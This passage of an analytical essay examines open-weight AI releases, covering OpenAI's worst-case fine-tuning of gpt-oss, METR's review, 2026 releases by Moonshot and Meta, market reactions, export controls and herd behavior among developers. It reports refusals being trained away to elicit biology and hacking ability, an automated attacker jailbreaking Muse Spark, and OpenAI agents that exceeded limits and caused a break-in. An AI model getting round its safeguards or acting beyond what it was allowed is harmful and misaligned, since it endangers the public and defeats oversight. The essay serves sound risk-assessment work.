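| Long questions about the stages of making a biological threat | Above their 20% | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Above the 63% of a high-scoring scientist, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below their 54% | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
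| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below their 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all of them |

On the long questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it did better than the experts, which a test of refusals alone would not have shown.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to what open models could do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High.

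The finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was itself not far below the High threshold. METR, a research organization that reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had outscored the experts on three of four biology tests and fallen short only at finding errors in published procedures. In July, OpenAI had started to treat a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Fine-tuned gpt-oss also roughly equaled o3 on SecureBio's tests. The best evidence that the fine-tuned model was still below High is that it was worse than experienced scientists at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory.

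Those tests are proxies too. The model had to find a mistake in a written procedure, and nobody used its advice to carry out an experiment. A model might also help an attacker in ways that none of the tests measured.

The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training text and cut some biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues also trained away o4-mini's refusals and compared the two models. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because it had learned from about twice as much biology text and was about as good as gpt-oss at general tasks, but it did not. Casper and colleagues found the research on filtering encouraging, but OpenAI's milder filtering, which left in a lot of biology text, seems to have removed little ability. The result may also mean that attackers would gain little by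 training gpt-oss on the missing biology text.

### Hacking

To test hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or a server to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On that test, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

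The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps to complete an attack. No model completed any of them without hints. OpenAI judged four of the five to be easy, and the researchers expected a security professional could solve them all.

Fine-tuning helped less with hacking than with biology because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and web access rarely helped it. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already tried to correct such habits in its general training, and training on a few hundred more puzzles changed little.

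An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated the effect of repeated attempts with the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail in the same way. Suppose p is 10%. With ten independent attempts, α is 1 and the share solved is about 65%. If the attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and α is 0.5, it is only about 28%.

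OpenAI's researchers estimated from gpt-oss's results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate is only partly reassuring, because no developer monitors an attacker who runs downloaded weights.

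OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking results only with o3's. It did not test whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models people could already download, so the hacking half of the assessment did not use the argument that the capability was already public. The case for releasing gpt-oss despite its hacking ability was that it was not good enough at hacking to be very dangerous.

### A baseline that was too low and kept moving

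Wallace and colleagues did not give the three Chinese models the dangerous training or the tools they gave gpt-oss. They said they lacked the capacity to retrain every model they compared. As a partial substitute, they included a Perplexity research product that apparently combined R1 with web search. But they mostly compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models much as their developers had released them.

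This understated the baseline, and so probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to it. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access, and an attacker could do both to R1 or Kimi K2. The finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore stronger than it would have been if OpenAI had trained only its rivals' models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without retraining.

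The shortcut left open the more important question of whether anyone could have used the same training to push R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 over the High threshold. If so, the danger OpenAI was trying not to create already existed, and governments would have wanted to know. OpenAI was one of the few organizations with the tools to find out. The answer would also have helped show whether OpenAI's clause on rivals could apply.

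At first OpenAI mainly used R1-0528 for comparison, because it was the strongest open model available. Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 came out during the tests, too late for SecureBio to include them in its work, so OpenAI tested them itself. It concluded that both could compete with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology.

Qwen3's reasoning version appeared on 25 July, after the week in which OpenAI had planned to launch gpt-oss. If OpenAI had launched then, it would have had to make its case without Qwen3. The delay gave OpenAI time for safety tests, but it also made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to what was public. Nothing suggests that OpenAI waited for that second reason. But a finding of low marginal risk needs a date, because a rival's release can change it within a week even if the model stays the same.

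Wallace and colleagues recognized the problem that the baseline rises with every release. They warned that open models could reach High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They said developers should also consider absolute risk, as OpenAI did with its question about the High threshold.

OpenAI also acknowledged limits to its attack. The training data were small and left out whole skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI used fairly simple tools and did not try a long second round of training on the scientific text it had filtered out. Some margins of error were several points wide, about as large as the lead over R1-0528. A determined attacker with more time might get further, and better tools built after August 2025 would work on the same weights. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found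 new safety problems in the model.

OpenAI also gave up little commercially by accepting these conditions. Rao had predicted in April that it would choose a model that was "big—but not too big", because it couldn't let the model compete with the ones it sold. gpt-oss fitted that description, since it was a little weaker than o3 and came out just before GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, since a smaller model carries less risk of misuse and gives rivals less to distill. Much the same model suited both safety and profit, so we can't tell from the release which OpenAI would have chosen if they had conflicted.

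### What METR could check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. It had made 17 of the recommendations. It reported that OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, but its own table lists only 8:

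| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR classed one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI first showed the reviewers results from a fine-tuned o4-mini, then used their advice to change the tests before experimenting on gpt-oss. An early version of the test on published laboratory procedures had overstated the models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. It also gave gpt-oss extra practice at finding errors in such procedures, a weakness that had kept o3 below the experts. Without that practice, a low score might only have meant that OpenAI had not tried hard enough to raise it.

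OpenAI kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible for the company within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or help that attackers might get from someone else's legitimate work. For example, if a biology company retrained gpt-oss at great expense and published the result, an attacker could start from a much better model than the one OpenAI had tested.

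METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of how OpenAI defined its thresholds in the published study and in an earlier draft. METR said it had not changed its conclusions.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was also about the thresholds. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model was High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgment from test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had fixed them in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

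Outsiders can therefore check OpenAI's comparison with rivals more easily than its finding about the High threshold. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, fine-tune them and run the public tests, although some of OpenAI's biology questions are private. But nobody outside the company can tell how close the fine-tuned model came to the High threshold, or whether OpenAI would have had to withhold a model that scored five points more. METR suggested that a developer could show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests. The developer could still revise its thresholds as tests improved, but could not change those for a given round after seeing the results.

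## What happened in 2026, when open models came close to the frontier?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, according to National Herald's *US bars government agencies from using China's DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The release caused little shock, probably because a strong, cheap open-weight model from China was no longer new. V4 was also about five months behind the frontier in AISI's hacking tests.

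Releases that caused no alarm could still change which models people used. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of the tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold, and most of the growth went to open models and other companies.

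### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens at once. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. It ranked third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, had scored 51. On a test of long office projects, K3 came second to Fable 5.

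K3 was closed for its first eleven days, though Moonshot had promised to open it. People could use it through Moonshot's service, which soon had more customers than it could handle, and Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. A rival that released something then could not yet have said that K3's abilities were public in the way R1's had been.

American companies responded quickly. Taboga noted that Anthropic retook the top of the index with Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 appeared, and that Google also released new models. Anthropic could not have trained Opus 5 in that time. Some commentators think American developers hold finished models until a rival gets ahead, but Taboga found no public evidence that they do. If they did, a rival's release might change a launch date without shortening the tests, because the developer could have finished testing while holding the model.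 Release dates would also be poor evidence of how long a developer spent on safety.

### What investors reacted to

Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, compared how markets moved around the releases of R1 and K3. For each share or index he took the closing price on the first and last day of a short window and calculated

change = (last price − first price) / first price

The table gives some of his results.

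| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no figure | −1.8% |

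These figures don't show how much of each fall the models caused. To estimate that, economists usually work out how a share would have moved anyway, given the rest of the market, and subtract it. Taboga did not, and he warned readers to treat his numbers as descriptions. Both windows were during earnings seasons. In July, investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The choice of dates also affects the comparison, because the R1 window, from a Friday to a Monday, covers one day's trading and the K3 window covers two. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may be trading.

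After subtracting the S&P 500's fall as a crude correction for the wider market's fall, Nvidia's drop was still much larger in January 2025 (about 15.5 percentage points) than in July 2026 (about 3.1).

Taboga explains this by what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek reported very low training costs and charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If good models were that cheap to make and run, companies might need fewer chips. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and used a lot of them. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, about 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. So investors mostly learned from K3 that one more company was selling models of this quality. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which depended on selling such models, fell the most. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open-weight models but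 have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved.

Judging by the next year or so, investors misread R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Investors had a great deal of money at stake and still drew a poor conclusion from a week of news, which is a reason to be wary of developers who claim to have learned quickly from a rival's release.

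The table bears on the competitive claim, that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, though it doesn't measure danger. If Taboga is right, an open release mainly hurts companies that sell much the same thing and little else. Google and OpenAI have apps, business customers and data centers that competitors can't get by downloading a model, so they had less to lose from K3 than Zhipu did, and less excuse for cutting corners in response. The OpenRouter figures give this some support, since traffic to the leading American closed models grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. But those models' share also fell from 64% to 23%, and that may influence a chief executive more than the growth in traffic.

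### Where K3's abilities came from

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of copying its Claude models by distillation. It counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges, about 3.4 million of which it attributed to Moonshot. Taboga points out that Moonshot's requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning by agents, the areas where K3's reported results were later strongest. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3, and nobody has tested the charge in court. According to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, the US government has made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, and Beijing has dismissed those accusations.

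The charge complicates the claim that a capability is already public. If K3 learned partly from Claude, some of what K3 made public came from an American company's service. An American developer that cited K3 to justify a release could be citing a copy of American work, and K3 would be weaker evidence that others were bound to reach the same ability on their own.

Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that distillation explains everything. One is that developers increasingly hide their models' full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. The other is that a model trained to imitate another has seen only the situations its teacher got into, and may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a small chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in T steps is

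1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A model trained to imitate another may therefore answer single questions well and still fail at long tasks. K3 did well on long tasks, so either Moonshot taught it to recover from errors through its own reinforcement learning, or imitation works better than we would expect from this argument.

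The industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came out on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot unveiled K3 and three days before the company published the model's weights. The letter's signatories warned against premature restrictions while Washington was deciding how to respond to a Chinese model near the frontier.

### Meta closes Muse Spark, then opens it

Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights since Llama 2. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new research group, without publishing the weights. The model ran in the Meta AI app and website, and Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool, "at least for the moment."

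Later that month Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covered chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of human control. Meta's safety framework allows it to release a "high risk" model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta rated the risks from hacking and loss of control moderate or lower. It rated the chemical and biological risk high because it could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would materially help someone carry out an attack. With safeguards, it rated that risk moderate or lower.

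Meta had the model refuse dangerous requests, ran systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' behavior over longer periods. Of these safeguards, only the refusals could come with downloaded weights. The lower rating was for Muse Spark inside Meta AI, and Meta made no claim in the report about how the model would behave if outsiders ran the weights themselves.

The refusals did not always hold, even on Meta's own computers. The system refused 98% of requests on one biology test, but an automated attacker that could adapt over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

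Meta also had evidence about what was already public. It had built tests around the obstacles that normally stop people from making such weapons, and it gave them to three unnamed open models. The best of the three scored 53% on the chemical tests, compared with 67% for Muse Spark. It did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological tests, scoring 56% to Muse Spark's 50%, and both scored 92% on carrying out an operation. Meta could have used these results in April to argue that publishing Muse Spark would add little, but it didn't. Outsiders could not have checked that argument without knowing which model Meta meant, and the other two open models were far behind.

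### Muse Glimmer

In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, reproduces Meta's account of the risks on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Because Glimmer was generally weaker than Muse Spark, Meta did not count it as a frontier model under its framework, but assessed its risks anyway. For hacking and loss of control, Meta inferred that Glimmer's risk was moderate or lower because Muse Spark had received that rating. The inference is reasonable but limited, because Meta had partly based Muse Spark's hacking rating on refusals and monitoring, and nobody can monitor a downloaded copy of Glimmer.

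Meta did test Glimmer in chemistry and biology, and here it made the counterfactual claim explicitly. Meta thought Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats" because it was about as capable as other open models of its size and less capable than larger ones. One of the larger models was K3, whose weights had come out only weeks before.

The comparison with models of the same size is the stronger half of this argument. K3 is much too large for an ordinary computer, while Glimmer can run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so K3 is a poor substitute for someone who wants to work in private. Google's Gemma 4 is about as easy to run as Glimmer and did better on four of the six tests, so it is hard to see what Glimmer gave an attacker that Gemma hadn't, at least on the knowledge those tests cover. Meta's page gives no results from the sort of deliberate retraining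 OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

Meta included K3 for context, but K3's scores are more interesting when compared with those of Muse Spark, which Meta had tested on the same six benchmarks in April.

| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 54.4% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| VCT (virology) | 49.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
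| WMDP-Bio | 88.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| WMDP-Chem | 85.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 87.3% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

K3 did better than Muse Spark on three tests and worse on three. The results come from different documents, and Meta may have changed its methods a little in between. The tests also measure knowledge and troubleshooting rather than the obstacles to making a weapon, and Meta gave no figures for K3 on those obstacles. Still, by Meta's numbers, anyone could now download a model that scored about as well on dangerous biology as one Meta had rated high risk if released without safeguards.

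### Muse Spark Open

Meta had also promised to open a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. It published the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. Arab48's report on the release (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, confirms that the model is based on version 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's services. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token.

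Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) devoted three short paragraphs to safety. Meta wrote that the model had shown strong safeguards and had "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. People could download the weights that day, before Meta had published the full report.

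In April, Meta had needed refusals, detection and monitoring to bring down Muse Spark's rating in chemistry and biology. In October, it released a later version to people it could not monitor and relied on more safety training, although OpenAI had shown with gpt-oss that fine-tuning can remove such training. Meta may have removed some of the dangerous knowledge itself, or its newer tests may have shown that the April rating was too cautious. It had also renamed its framework since April and may have revised the thresholds. Or it may have decided that K3 had made the release less important. Meta did not say in its short announcement which of these explains the decision, and only an overcautious April rating would clearly give other developers reason to worry less.

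K3 would be an imperfect excuse in any case. Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so it would not fit. Meta had therefore made abilities like K3's easier to use at home, where no hosting company can see what people do. On a coding test in Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and K3 scored 85, according to Arab48. Comparing only the scores would miss that Muse Spark Open, though less capable at some things, was more accessible.

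Meta's executives gave other reasons for publishing. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. He has also suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But Meta was keeping its own best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. He expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted that work to stay centered in the United States.

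These remarks suggest that Meta publishes its second-best model and sells its best. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss. The policy gives the public some warning, but a company that cared only about profit would also adopt it, and Meta's license for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use. Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power would apply more strongly to Muse Wonder than to a model that several others already match.

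### OpenAI holds back

OpenAI was more restrained over the same months. It released GPT-6 Astra in September but reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

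Meta published Muse Spark Open in the month when GPT-6.1 Astra had been due, and Reflection and Mistral published weights too. None of those models was known to match Astra at hacking, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the capability was already public and that its restraint protected nobody. When a company is at the frontier, no rival has released a model with the same capability, so its restraint is more useful and its decision is easier to explain without mentioning rivals.

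OpenAI held back because of its own test results and the trouble its agents had already caused, including the break-in at Hugging Face. This private evidence of danger outweighed the wish to keep up, at least for a while, which shows that competition does not decide every release, even after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. No rival had published a model equal to GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is less clear how long OpenAI could have held back if one had.

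### Washington bans DeepSeek from its own computers

The US government treated Chinese open models more as a trade and data problem than as a source of dangerous abilities. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the Trump administration had held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

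The Department of Homeland Security then took a narrower measure, ordering civilian federal agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models. The order's cover is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but the department did not file the public notice until 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The department has no authority over the military or the intelligence services, and the order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek.

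Officials worried that government data could reach China, where the authorities can demand access to companies' servers. That is a sound objection to DeepSeek's app, but a weaker one to running the weights on an American agency's own machines. Taboga argues that rules should treat the two differently, but still require checks on downloaded weights for their own risks. The order covers both, but only for use inside the government, so it doesn't affect a criminal who downloads the same model.

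China's commerce ministry called on Washington to revoke the order and to take such disputes to the two countries' new dialogue on AI, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The order was still in force in late October, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November. As of August, Congress had not passed a broader bill to keep hostile countries' AI out of federal agencies.

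### Beijing proposes a license

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology had proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict the weights and source code of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. K3 is one of the models large enough to qualify. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also mentions a limit based on the computing power used in training.

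In October the rules were still a draft, with comments due to the ministries by 15 November, but one requirement applied immediately. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the rules are pending, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests Beijing wanted better information before deciding what to license. Registration covers licensing a technology abroad, among other things, but what counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting a metal.

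The commerce ministry defended the draft on safety grounds, citing the risk that non-state groups would use advanced AI to attack critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. But the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses, for open-source exports. The exemption makes sense, since no license can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The streamlined procedures are harder to reconcile with the ministry's safety concerns. A Chinese company might have to wait for permission to license a powerful model to one foreign bank, but could get automatic approval to release it to everyone, including those non-state groups.

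A wish to control a useful export explains the proposal better than fear of misuse does. ChinaTalk describes the list as technologies whose supply China can use as leverage, and foreign companies now depend on Chinese open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

The thresholds would also be an awkward measure of danger. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would miss a model the size of Muse Spark Open, even though Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high risk without safeguards. A place in the world's top ten depends on other models, so a model could leave the restricted group when ten better ones appeared, even though it kept all its dangerous abilities.

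## Were developers learning from each other's releases or excusing their own?

Meta pointed to other open models when it published Muse Glimmer, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models, and Anthropic loosened its policy partly because of what it expected rivals to do. Each may have meant what it wrote, but a company can follow its rivals in good faith and still learn almost nothing from them, as economists showed in two 1992 papers.

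### How careful companies can repeat a mistake

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. General opinion favors A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the first person to arrive has the one that favors A, and chooses A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels her own, so she follows general opinion and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, because the second would have chosen A whatever her tip was. Everyone ends up in A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

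Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade starts when someone has watched the people ahead of them and their best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or wants to fit in.

Suppose three AI companies, Birch, Cedar and Alder, have each built a model with the same new capability, which is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. The companies can see each other's releases but not their test results.

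Birch gets a good result, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that the capability is safe, and releases. Cedar then releases too. If Cedar had got a bad result, it would have canceled Birch's good one and left the odds even. Banerjee assumes that people in that position follow their own evidence, so Cedar would have held back. Its release therefore tells Alder that Cedar's result was also good. Alder's own test comes out badly. Starting from even odds, Alder multiplies by 2 for each good result and by ½ for its bad one:

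1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

The odds are still 2 to 1 in favor of "safe", so Alder releases despite its own test. A fourth company knows Alder would have released either way, so it counts only the first two tests. After fifty releases, the industry would still be relying on two test results. If the capability is dangerous, there is a one-in-nine chance that both tests missed it.

Bikhchandani and his colleagues had people toss a coin when the odds were even. Cedar's release is then weaker evidence, because a company with a bad result would have released half the time. Alder still releases, but at odds of only 1.25 to 1. They also worked out how often a long line of people ends up making the right choice, if each private signal is right with probability p:

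chance of ending up right = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For tests that are right two times in three, this comes to about 71%. A company that relied only on its own test would be right 67% of the time. Copying therefore improves the average decision slightly, but it also leads the companies to make their mistakes together.

A cascade can end quickly if somebody publishes a test result. After the first two releases, the public evidence favors "safe" by 4 to 1. One published bad result, no more reliable than the others, would cut that to 2 to 1. The next company with a bad result of its own would then face even odds and, on Banerjee's assumption, hold back. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed this fragility and thought it explained why fashions change so suddenly. It also gives outside testers a reason to publish quickly. CAISI's results on R1 came out more than eight months after the model,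 too late to influence the releases of that spring.

The AI industry fits these models only loosely. The diners in Banerjee's example gain nothing from eating where others eat, whereas a developer can lose customers if its rivals release and it doesn't. Bikhchandani and his colleagues treated effects like this as a separate explanation for why people act alike. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), a review of research on investors, similarly separates learning from the effects of payoffs and reputation. Someone who sees only that two fund managers bought the same share can't tell whether each thought the other knew something or each feared for his reputation if he acted differently.

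### How much a rival's release can teach

In the cascade, Birch released only because its test result was good. A real company might release after a bad result because it is afraid of falling behind. Call the probability of this r. If the capability is safe, Birch releases with probability 2/3 + r/3, and if it is dangerous, with probability 1/3 + 2r/3. The strength of Birch's release as evidence of safety is the ratio of the two:

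likelihood ratio = (2/3 + r/3) / (1/3 + 2r/3)

When r is 0, the ratio is 2, and Birch's release should cut a rival's estimate of the danger from 50% to 33%. When r is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.08 and the estimate falls only to 48%. Alder would then need to see ten such releases before they outweighed a single bad result of its own, even if the ten companies had decided independently. When r is 1, Birch would have released whatever its test showed, so its release is not evidence.

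If Birch instead holds back because of its test, it must have had a bad result and resisted the pressure to release. For any r below 1, that is twice as likely when the capability is dangerous as when it is safe. Birch's restraint should therefore raise Alder's estimate that the capability is dangerous from 50% to 67%, even in an industry where almost everyone releases almost everything. This assumes that Birch is not keeping the model closed to sell access to it. A developer that treated its rivals' conduct as evidence would react more to the models they withheld over safety than to the ones they released.

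There are reasons to think r is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. Suppose that the first company to release earns 10 and the second earns 1, and that a catastrophe is equally likely whichever goes first. The expected loss is then the same in both outcomes, so going first is better by 9 however large the catastrophe would be. In the paper's model, companies stop taking bets they expect to lose only when the law makes them liable for twice the shared cost. The calculation changes if one company's restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, because the expected loss would then differ between the two outcomes.

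*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and let them choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid better, but carried a private risk for the player who chose it. Participants chose it often in every version of the game, including one in which that risk could reach 90%. Competition was enough to produce unsafe choices, without anyone concluding that the unsafe option was safer than it looked. The participants came mainly from South Africa and Poland and were playing a simplified game, so the result is only a rough guide to how executives behave, since they answer to staff, boards and regulators.

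For real developers, r is evidently below 1. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the public in spring 2026 because of concerns about hacking, as Zhang noted. But the evidence of danger was strong in both cases. A company with only a mildly worrying result might behave much more like the experiment's participants.

The formula also assumes that the rival ran a test. DeepSeek published no thorough safety tests with R1. Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Both companies may have tested their models privately, but other developers had little reason to treat either release as evidence of good test results.

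### How much a quiet period can teach

A developer might instead learn from what happens after a rival's release. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that everyone could see. After a year without one, its estimate should be

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

On the same assumptions, the eleven days between R1 and o3-mini would have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 19.95%. Reaching 10% would take nearly eight quiet years.

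Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open models "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety." That is slightly too strong, because a year without visible harm is some evidence of safety. How much depends on how quickly harm would show. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of causing visible harm within a year, as one might expect with mass fraud, a year without any would lower a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous to about 2%. By 2025 developers could therefore have learned a good deal about whether open models led to widespread scams, provided someone was tracking them, but very little about whether the models could lead to a pandemic.

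### What people inside the companies said

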